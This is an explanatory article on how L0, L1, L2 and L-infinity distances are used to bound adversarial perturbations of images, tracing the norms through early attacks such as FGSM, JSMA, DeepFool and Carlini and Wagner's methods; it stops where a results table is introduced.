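# Lp-norm distances between inputs in adversarial machine learning, and their limits

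## Adversarial examples and what the Lp distances measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong, even though their meaning to people should stay the same. In the standard case, an image classifier labels one photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks nearly the same. To measure how close the two images are, researchers usually compute an *Lp distance* from the differences between their pixel values. The formula has one parameter, the exponent p, which is usually set to 0, 1, 2 or infinity.

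To a program, an image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of h × w brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step on the 0 to 1 scale is 1/255, and fractions such as 8/255 are common in this literature.

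A classifier takes such a list and computes one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. Logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become roughly 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the classifier outputs "cat". An attacker who wants the output "dog" must change the pixel values so that the dog logit rises above the cat logit.

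That attack is *targeted*, because it succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model labels the cat as anything other than a cat (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). Targeted attacks need larger changes, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference is modest, and even smaller for larger images.

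### Why the definition needs a distance

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and δ = x′ − x is the *perturbation*, the list of differences between them. The model's answer is f(x), and c(x) is the correct class, which for photographs means the class that people assign. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions of an adversarial example in use. The first requires the model's answer to change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The second requires the answer to be wrong for the altered image as it now looks: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The third requires the answer to differ from the correct class of the original: f(x′) ≠ c(x).

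Now suppose that the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the model correctly classifies it as a dog. The first and third definitions both count this as a successful attack, because the model's output has changed and differs from the correct class of the original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position* that replacing a cat by a dog "is not an interesting attack", and give this as the reason the field limited the Lp distance from each input, as a proxy for visual similarity.

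Only the definition that uses c(x′) handles the case correctly on its own. But nobody can compute c(x′), because it is what people would call the altered image, and an attack program may try thousands of candidates for a single photograph, far too many to show to anyone. A distance takes little computation. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions: the model classifies x correctly, it classifies x′ differently, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some distance and ε, the *radius*, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

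The third condition assumes that small changes under D do not alter the true class, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) states explicitly. If this assumption holds and the model was right about the original input, the three definitions coincide, and no human needs to judge whether the true class has changed. If the assumption fails, a model that correctly changes its answer is counted as wrong.

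Some definitions of an adversarial example do not include a distance. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not the attacker started from another image. The US standards institute NIST (2025) allows for definitions with or without a distance, since it writes that the attacker changes the classification "often with only minimal perturbation".

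### The formula and its four common cases

For a perturbation with d entries, the p-norm is

‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + |δ2|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p)

and the Lp distance between two images is the p-norm of their difference. The exponent settles how a few large changes weigh against many small ones.

L1 (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes, so a given total change counts the same whether it falls on one pixel or is spread over a thousand. L2 (p = 2) is ordinary Euclidean length. It squares each change, so doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum. For the same total change, L2 is therefore larger when the change is concentrated in a few values than when it is spread over many. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit L∞ is the size of the largest single change. An attacker with an L∞ limit can change every value in the image by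 up to that limit, and the distance is no greater than if only one value had changed by that amount.

L0, at the other extreme, counts how many entries changed and ignores by how much, so changing a pixel value from 0 to 1 adds as much to the distance as changing it by 1/255. Despite its name, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation must double its norm but leaves the number of changed entries the same. The Lp formula is also undefined at p = 0, where the outer exponent would be 1/0. The name comes from the sum inside the brackets, where each non-zero term approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so the sum approaches the number of changed entries.

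Papers also differ in what they count when they measure L0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed, because, they argue, it makes little sense to assume that an attacker can alter one colour but not another. Others count colour values. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (2019) assigns an L0 budget of 3 to an attack on one pixel, and Sharif and colleagues give 3,072 as the largest possible L0 for an image with 1,024 pixels. Two papers can therefore report L0 figures that differ by a factor of three for the same perturbation.

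The attacker's best strategy depends on the norm. Suppose a simplified classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the attacker wants to raise it. With an L1 budget, the attacker should put the whole change into the value with the largest weight, as far as the range from 0 to 1 allows. With an L2 budget, the attacker should change every value in proportion to its weight. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker should move every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the gain for each norm from a general inequality and concludes that the norm and the radius are part of the specification of robustness, so "robust" has no definite meaning without them.

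### One image, two perturbations

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels. That makes 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. One way to alter such an image is to turn a single black pixel white, which changes three numbers from 0 to 1. Another is to add 8/255, about 3% of the full range, to every number, assuming this takes none of them above 1.

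| Distance | One pixel from black to white | Every number raised by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 1 | 1,024 |
| L0, in colour values | 3 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 3 | 96.4 |
| L2 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.031 |

The two changes have the same L2 size to within half a percent. The overall brightening is 32 times as large as the white dot in L1 and about a thousand times as large in L0, but only 1/32 as large in L∞. Many other changes have the same L2 size. For example, shifting all three colours of a 4 × 4 patch by a quarter of the range also gives 1.73. A person would describe the three results quite differently, as a dot, a slightly brighter picture and a tinted square, but they can't be distinguished by L2 distance alone.

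*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that changing a single pixel could move 68.36% of the CIFAR-10 test images it used into at least one wrong class. For ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes, the figure was 16.04%.

L1 also has a limitation, because the same total change can be concentrated in a few values or spread over thousands. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, describe this difference with a quantity they call effective support, which is L1 squared divided by L2 squared. It is 9/3 = 3 for the white pixel and 3,072 for the uniform brightening, which in both cases is exactly the number of values changed. When the changes are uneven, it gives a rough count of the values that account for most of the perturbation.

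They then tested whether L1 attacks depend on concentrating the change in a few values, as the weighted-sum example suggests. They kept the total L1 budget fixed, capped how far any single value could move, and then tightened the cap. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and data set, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. For one attack on a standard ImageNet classifier, success fell only from 89% to 85% under a cap of 4/255. The L1 distance therefore doesn't determine how a perturbation is distributed across the input, and the attacker can often choose whether to concentrate it or spread it out.

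### Converting between norms and between image sizes

The distances constrain one another, though loosely. For any perturbation with d entries,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d · L2 ≤ d · L∞.

The most important bound in practice is L2 ≤ √d · L∞. It holds because L2 is the square root of a sum of d squares, none of which can exceed the square of the largest change, L∞. The two sides are equal when every entry changes by the same amount, as in the uniform brightening. When only one entry changes, L1, L2 and L∞ are all equal.

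For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so the L∞ radius of 8/255 used in many experiments corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.739, the value that *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives for this conversion. A proof that a model's answer cannot change within L2 distance 1.739 therefore also covers L∞ distance 8/255. But the L2 guarantee is much harder to meet because, as the table shows, it must also cover a pixel that goes from black to white. In the opposite direction, a guarantee for L∞ distance 8/255 yields a guarantee only for L2 distance 8/255, or 0.031.

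Since d appears in these bounds, the changes that a fixed radius allows depend on the size of the image. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that if each value changes by about the same amount, the Lp size of the perturbation grows like d^(1/p). They therefore set the radius for each norm to ε∞ · d^(1/p), where ε∞ is a constant. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values. Raising them all by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 12.2, seven times the distance for the small image, although each pixel brightens by the same amount. An L2 distance of 1.74 spread evenly over the larger image changes each value by little more than 1/255.

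This scaling rule suits perturbations that cover the whole image, but not local ones. Changing one pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1.73 at any resolution, although that pixel is 1/1,024 of a 32×32 image and only 1/50,176 of a 224×224 image.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a finding. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on the same photographs at several resolutions and measured how much distortion an attack needed to succeed on 90% of them. They used the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. For a ResNet-50 that cleans its input with a denoising filter, tested on photographs of vegetable seeds, the required error fell from 0.0000711 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000176 at 400 × 400. By this per-pixel measure, the attack became four times easier. The L2 distance, however, rose from 0.93 to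 2.91, so anyone comparing raw L2 radii would conclude that the model for large images was three times harder to fool. The per-pixel measure is more sensible for comparisons across image sizes, at least when the perturbation spreads over the whole image, because a raw L2 radius is not adjusted for the number of pixels.

### Three senses of "similar"

An Lp distance measures how far an image has moved from its original. Whether that is the right quantity to measure depends on what "similar" should mean. Sharif and colleagues point out that the word is ambiguous, since two images may count as similar because both contain the colour blue or because nobody can tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve, and three of their categories correspond to three senses of "similar" that papers on adversarial examples often fail to distinguish.

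An altered image may be *indistinguishable* from the original, meaning that an observer comparing the two cannot say which is which.

An adversarial example may also be *visibly changed but of the same class*. Here the observer only has to name what the image shows. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind them, because they can still watch the fight.

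Finally, an input may be *inconspicuous*, meaning that an inspector who sees it by itself notices nothing wrong. For example, a recording that contains hidden commands for a voice assistant has to pass for an ordinary voicemail or advertisement. It need not resemble any particular earlier recording, and there may be no original.

An image that nobody can tell from an ordinary original also keeps its label and looks unaltered, but an image can have either of these last two properties without the other. A photograph of a cat with a bright square pasted over the ear still shows a cat, though it looks tampered with. If an untouched photograph of a dog is sent in its place, the image looks unaltered but shows the wrong animal. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets two separate conditions in its definition of adversarial examples made without an Lp limit. People must give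 the altered image the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance of the rating they give to real images.

An Lp limit fits the first sense most naturally, because both compare an altered image with its original. When an attacker only has to preserve the class, the limit can serve as a cautious substitute for that requirement, provided the radius is small enough that no permitted change would lead people to label the image differently. It fits the inspector less well, because someone who never sees the original cannot tell how much the image has changed.

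## Why the first attacks used Lp norms

Researchers were using distances to limit attackers as early as 2005, when the distance stood for what a change cost the attacker. How visible the change was did not come into it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who rewrites a message until a filter accepts it. One version of the message sells the product best, and every departure from it makes the pitch a little weaker. If x describes that ideal message by n features, such as which words occur in it, and x′ describes the version the spammer sends, the cost is

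a1|x′1 − x1| + a2|x′2 − x2| + … + an|x′n − xn|

where ai is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name would hurt the pitch more than deleting most other words, so it has a higher price. If every price is 1, the cost is simply the L1 distance, and for features that only record whether a word occurs, it is the number of words added or removed.

Biggio's group in Cagliari took the same view. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote that the right distance is "application specific" and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Their main case was a detector that looked for malware in PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but may corrupt the file by removing any, so the researchers allowed the counts only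 to rise. The L1 distance was then the number of keywords added. They raised the limit on this number from 0 to 50 and measured how many malicious files escaped a detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless ones. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

As a demonstration, they also made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, again under an L1 limit. The limit was a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. For the PDF, the distance measured work the attacker had to do. But with image-editing software, changing a pixel by a hundred grey levels takes no more work than changing it by one, so a limit on pixel changes needs some other justification.

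### The nearest image with the wrong label

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in a study of what neural networks learn, not of security. The paper tested the smoothness assumption that if a network classifies an image correctly, it should also correctly classify everything very close to that image. Szegedy and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows. This is a reason to keep perturbations small, but it applies equally to every norm, and they gave no separate argument for choosing L2.

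Ideally, their attack would find the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm for which the network gives x + δ a chosen wrong label t, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve directly, partly because a label does not change gradually: it stays the same and then jumps. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a *loss*, a number that falls smoothly as the network gives t a higher probability, and minimised

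c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t).

The constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation counts relative to the loss. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is very small, the perturbation can be far larger than the attack needs. The attack solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c, looking for the closest image that the network labels t. For each value, it uses a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

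The attack succeeded on every image tested, in every network. Distortion here is the root mean square of the pixel changes, which equals the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to 0%. Random noise with a larger distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, so the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its L2 size. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps.

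L2 also suited another part of the study, which examined how much a network can magnify a small change. How much a layer can stretch a Euclidean distance depends on the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is easy to compute. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors gives an upper bound on how far the output can move for a given L2 change in the input. Szegedy and colleagues gave bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers, whose product is about 790,000. They pointed out that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

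### Changes too small to record

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the argument for L∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They observed that storing an image with 8 bits per value discards all differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. They reasoned that a classifier should not change its answer if every pixel changes by less than the precision of the sensor or the file, a condition that an L∞ limit expresses exactly.

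They also used L∞ to explain why adversarial examples exist. In the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, an attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can raise the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, this increase is ε · m · n. It grows with n, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. If ε is 1/255, the score can rise by 12m for a CIFAR-10 image and by 590m for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Many changes too small to record can therefore add up to a large change in the score, at least if the weights do not shrink as images grow.

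Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by ε:

δ = ε · sign(gradient).

The method needs only one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network, which was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. For a two-class linear model that separates 3s from 7s, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and it raised that model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

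The argument from precision does not cover this experiment, because a change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, far more than any file format discards. For MNIST they kept the same norm but justified it on the grounds that each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty. This justification depends on what a reader can recognise rather than on the precision of a sensor.

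FGSM's speed mattered as much as the argument behind it. L-BFGS was too slow to run on every image throughout training, so it had been hard to experiment with training on adversarial examples. With FGSM, the researchers could generate new examples continually as the network learned. Training on them reduced the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Few pixels, changed completely

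Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) counted changed pixels for a reason closer to the old idea of the attacker's effort. Their formal definition in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* allows any norm "appropriate" to the inputs, but in their experiments they measured distortion as the percentage of pixels altered. They thought that changing fewer features would make attacks much easier on inputs such as malware, which is harder to alter than an image.

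Their attack became known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and Carlini and Wagner describe it as optimised for L0. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how each output of the network responds to each input value. For every pixel, the attack uses the Jacobian to estimate how brightening that pixel would affect the output for the target class and the sum of the outputs for all other classes. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the target output and lowers that sum. Few single pixels do both, so the attack examines pairs.

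Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, while another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because brightening the first slightly raises the other classes' outputs and brightening the second slightly lowers the target's. Their derivatives sum to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack multiplies the two sums for each qualifying pair, chooses the pair with the largest product in absolute value, turns both pixels fully white and recalculates the derivatives. It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the budget runs out.

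When allowed to change up to 14.5% of an image's pixels, JSMA succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784.

Unlike the other two groups, Papernot and colleagues also showed their images to people. They asked 349 online participants whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. These results show that most of the altered images kept their class. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because someone can see thirty white specks on a digit and still read it.

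The same study also showed a weakness of L0. When the attack changed pixels by 70% of the range or less, people read the digits about as well as the originals, but when it changed them by the full range, their accuracy fell to about 90%. The researchers still used the full range, because smaller changes meant altering more pixels. L0 doesn't measure the size of each change, so minimising it favours making each change as large as possible.

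### The best step under each norm

Each of these norms limits the attacker in a different way, but L1, L2 and L∞ have a mathematical property in common that makes them easy to attack with. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so that gi is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i increases. For a small perturbation,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g1δ1 + g2δ2 + … + gdδd.

An attacker who wants the loss to be as high as possible must therefore maximise the sum g · δ = g1δ1 + … + gdδd while keeping ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, sets the ceiling:

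g · δ ≤ ‖g‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The largest possible rise is therefore ε · ‖g‖q. Mathematicians call the q-norm the *dual* of the p-norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives an explicit formula for the perturbation that reaches the ceiling, which for a limit of ε becomes

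δi = ε · sign(gi) · (|gi| / ‖g‖q)^(q−1).

The results match the strategies for the weighted-sum classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. For an L∞ limit, q is 1, so the exponent is 0 and the formula reduces to FGSM. For an L2 limit, q is 2 and the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. For an L1 limit, q is infinite, so each ratio below 1 goes to 0 and only the entry with the largest gradient changes. If several entries tie for the largest, the attacker can split the budget among them in any way.

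Take an input with only three values, a gradient of (6, −3, 2) and a limit of ε = 0.1.

| Limit | Best perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 1.1 |
| L2 ≤ 0.1 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 | 0.7 |
| L1 ≤ 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |

The L∞ attacker gains most because a limit of 0.1 allows larger perturbations under L∞ than under the other norms. The perturbation in the first row has an L2 length of 0.173. If it were scaled down to an L2 length of 0.1, it would raise the loss by 0.64, less than the 0.7 from a perturbation of the same length along the gradient.

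All these figures rest on the linear approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L∞ and L2 steps are optimal up to an error of order ε², so halving ε cuts the error to about a quarter. For larger limits, an attacker can use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. To return, the attacker clips the change to each input value under L∞, or shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length under L2. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, still uses these two procedures.

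L0 does not fit this scheme because it is not a norm and has no dual. An attacker with an L0 budget can push each chosen pixel to the end of its range, and the linear approximation may fail over so large a step. JSMA addresses this by recalculating the derivatives after changing each pair of pixels, but it has to search through as many as 306,936 pairs in a 28 × 28 image.

The derivation also explains earlier results on spam and malware. Against a linear filter whose features can take any value, Lowd and Meek found that the evasion with the lowest total penalty changes a single feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change. The attack on the linear PDF detector kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next. Both are the L1 solution, but Lowd and Meek's version gives each feature its own penalty. In the three-value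 example, if changing the first value carried six times the penalty of changing either of the others, the ratios would be 1, 3 and 2, and the attacker should change the second value instead. The image attacks dropped these separate penalties, so a pixel in an animal's eye counts the same as one in a plain background.

Defenders can use the same mathematics. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that averaging the loss on an original image and its worst perturbed copy is, for small ε, the same as adding ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient to the ordinary loss. Training against an attacker therefore penalises large gradients, and the attacker's norm determines how their size is measured. For an L1 attacker, the penalty depends only on the gradient's largest entry by magnitude. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) calls this "not very appealing" because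 it restrains the gradient in only one direction.

### Why later papers kept them

Lp norms offer simpler solutions than most other measures of similarity. Squared L2 is differentiable everywhere. L1 is differentiable except where some input value is unchanged, and L∞ is differentiable except where several values tie for the largest change. All three take negligible time to compute compared with running the network.

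The norms also require no knowledge of the subject matter. Biggio's group had to know which parts of a PDF an attacker can safely add, while FGSM needs only a list of numbers and a gradient. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* speculates that such attacks became popular partly because one short equation defines them and carrying them out takes no domain expertise. The early image papers fit this explanation, since they had to specify little beyond a norm and a radius.

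Once several papers had used the same norms, later researchers had a further reason to use them, since two attacks can be compared on the same images only if distortion is measured the same way for both. Carlini and Wagner gave this kind of reason for using L0, L2 and L∞. Most existing work used one of the three, and the defence they wanted to test had been claimed to be secure under two of them. Citing earlier work, they said that Lp norms approximate human perception reasonably well, but they acknowledged that no distance matches it perfectly and left the search for a better one to others.

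Before testing the norms on people, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel p-norms. Of these 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, 50% used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. The sample is small and weighted towards well-known work, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field, but other researchers were likely to copy these papers.

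The cited papers on the three original attacks do not contain the missing evidence. Only Papernot and colleagues showed participants altered images, and they asked which digit people saw, not whether the image looked different from the original.

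## Carlini and Wagner's attacks under three norms

By early 2016, researchers had published at least one attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞, but these attacks often missed adversarial examples that existed. This made it hard to test defences, since an attack could fail because the defence worked or because the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner wanted to build stronger attacks. Given an image and a chosen wrong class, each of their three attacks searches for the smallest perturbation, under one of the norms, that makes the classifier output that class. Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker has full access to the network.

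Some wrong classes are easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported three distances for each attack: to the easiest wrong class, to one chosen at random and to the hardest. For ImageNet, they estimated the easiest and hardest from a random sample of 100 classes.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already tried to find the smallest L2 perturbation, though only for untargeted attacks. Their method starts from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, f(x) = w · x + b. The boundary between the classes is then flat, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles:

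δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖2²

The L2 length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖2, the size of the score divided by how fast the score can change.

With more classes, DeepFool repeats this calculation for each wrong class, using the gap between its score and the current class's score. Suppose the current class is "cat". "Dog" trails it by 1, and that gap can close at a rate of 2 per unit of L2 distance. "Truck" trails by 4, but its gap can close at a rate of 20. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so DeepFool moves the input toward "truck", although "dog" has the higher score. Because a neural network's boundaries are curved, DeepFool recalculates after each step and continues until the label changes. It also lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

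On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. They also acknowledged that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

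### The L2 attack step by step

Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of Szegedy's group, which adds the size of the perturbation to a loss. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖2² + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the classifier is from outputting the target class t. They compared seven versions of f and chose one that uses the logits:

f(x′) = max(highest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ).

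In the earlier example, the logits are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". If the target is "truck", f starts at 4 − 0 = 4 and falls to 0 when the logit for "truck" equals the highest of the others. With κ = 0, f cannot fall below 0. Once "truck" leads, the attack can lower the total only by shrinking the perturbation, which moves the image back towards the original until it is just across the boundary. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until "truck" leads by 5. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that examples made with κ = 0 are fragile, because another slight change may restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances and higher values to make examples that also fool other networks.

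The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations, because its first steps moved quickly towards the target class without keeping the distance small. The smallest c that works is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases it gave a distance within 5% of the smallest that any c achieved, and in 98% of cases within 30%. The attack finds this c with 20 rounds of binary search.

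Most earlier attacks used cross-entropy for f. For a targeted attack, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. Carlini and Wagner write that the best and worst of their seven objectives differed by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy was the worst. Their measurements on MNIST do not support the claim about cross-entropy. With it, the attack always succeeded, and its perturbations were only 18% to 34% larger than those from the logit objective. Only objectives built on the probability itself gave perturbations at least three times as large, and those objectives also failed on many images.

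Their explanation is that no single value of c suits the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises fairly steadily, so its probability stays near zero most of the way and then climbs steeply. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. The search needs c to be around a million to make any progress at the start, but that is far too large later on.

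This explains the failures of the probability-based objectives better than it explains the weaker result for cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit trails by 20. Raising it by 1 increases the target's probability by less than four billionths, so an objective based on that probability barely changes. The logit objective falls by 1, and cross-entropy falls by almost exactly 1 too, because the logarithm cancels the exponential in the softmax. The two differ after the label has changed, when cross-entropy continues to fall as confidence in the target grows. That may be why its perturbations were somewhat larger.

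The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions, where a value has gone far past the limit and the gradient no longer shows the way back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel value in terms of a new variable w:

xi + δi = ½(tanh(wi) + 1).

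The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with random targets, clipping after each step did about as well as this substitution, and clipping inside the objective gave distances 18% larger.

For each value of c, the attack takes 10,000 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable separately. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions, but more slowly. Both methods can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack can also start from several random points near the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

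Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo the attack. If it does, the program changes one pixel value at a time until the classifier misclassifies the image again. This worked in every case. Most earlier researchers had ignored rounding, which rarely matters when pixels change by a tenth of the range.

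### Adapting the attack to L0 and L∞

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. If the change to a pixel shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the count of changed pixels stays the same, and it drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner therefore used their L2 attack to eliminate pixels one by one:

1. Run the L2 attack with all pixels free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f, which estimates how much that pixel contributes to the wrong label.
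3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.

The procedure repeats the last three steps until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it led to L0 distances 1.5 times as high, because the size of a pixel's change may not reflect how much it helps the attack. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding the most useful ones. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set of pixels.

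L∞ has a gradient almost everywhere, but gradient descent works poorly on it. Suppose the two largest changes in a perturbation are 0.50 and 0.49. The L∞ term penalises only the 0.50, so the next step may shrink it to 0.48 while the other grows to 0.51. The following step does the reverse, and the search oscillates without making progress.

To prevent this, the attack replaces the L∞ term with the total amount by which all changes exceed a threshold τ. With τ = 0.45, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.04, and minimizing it pushes both changes down at once. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time every change is below it. The search ends when the attack can no longer get all changes under the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.013, the average distance for CIFAR-10 with random targets, takes about 41 reductions.

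### Results against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For L∞, the strongest competing attack was iterative gradient sign, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. The table gives average distances over successful attacks.

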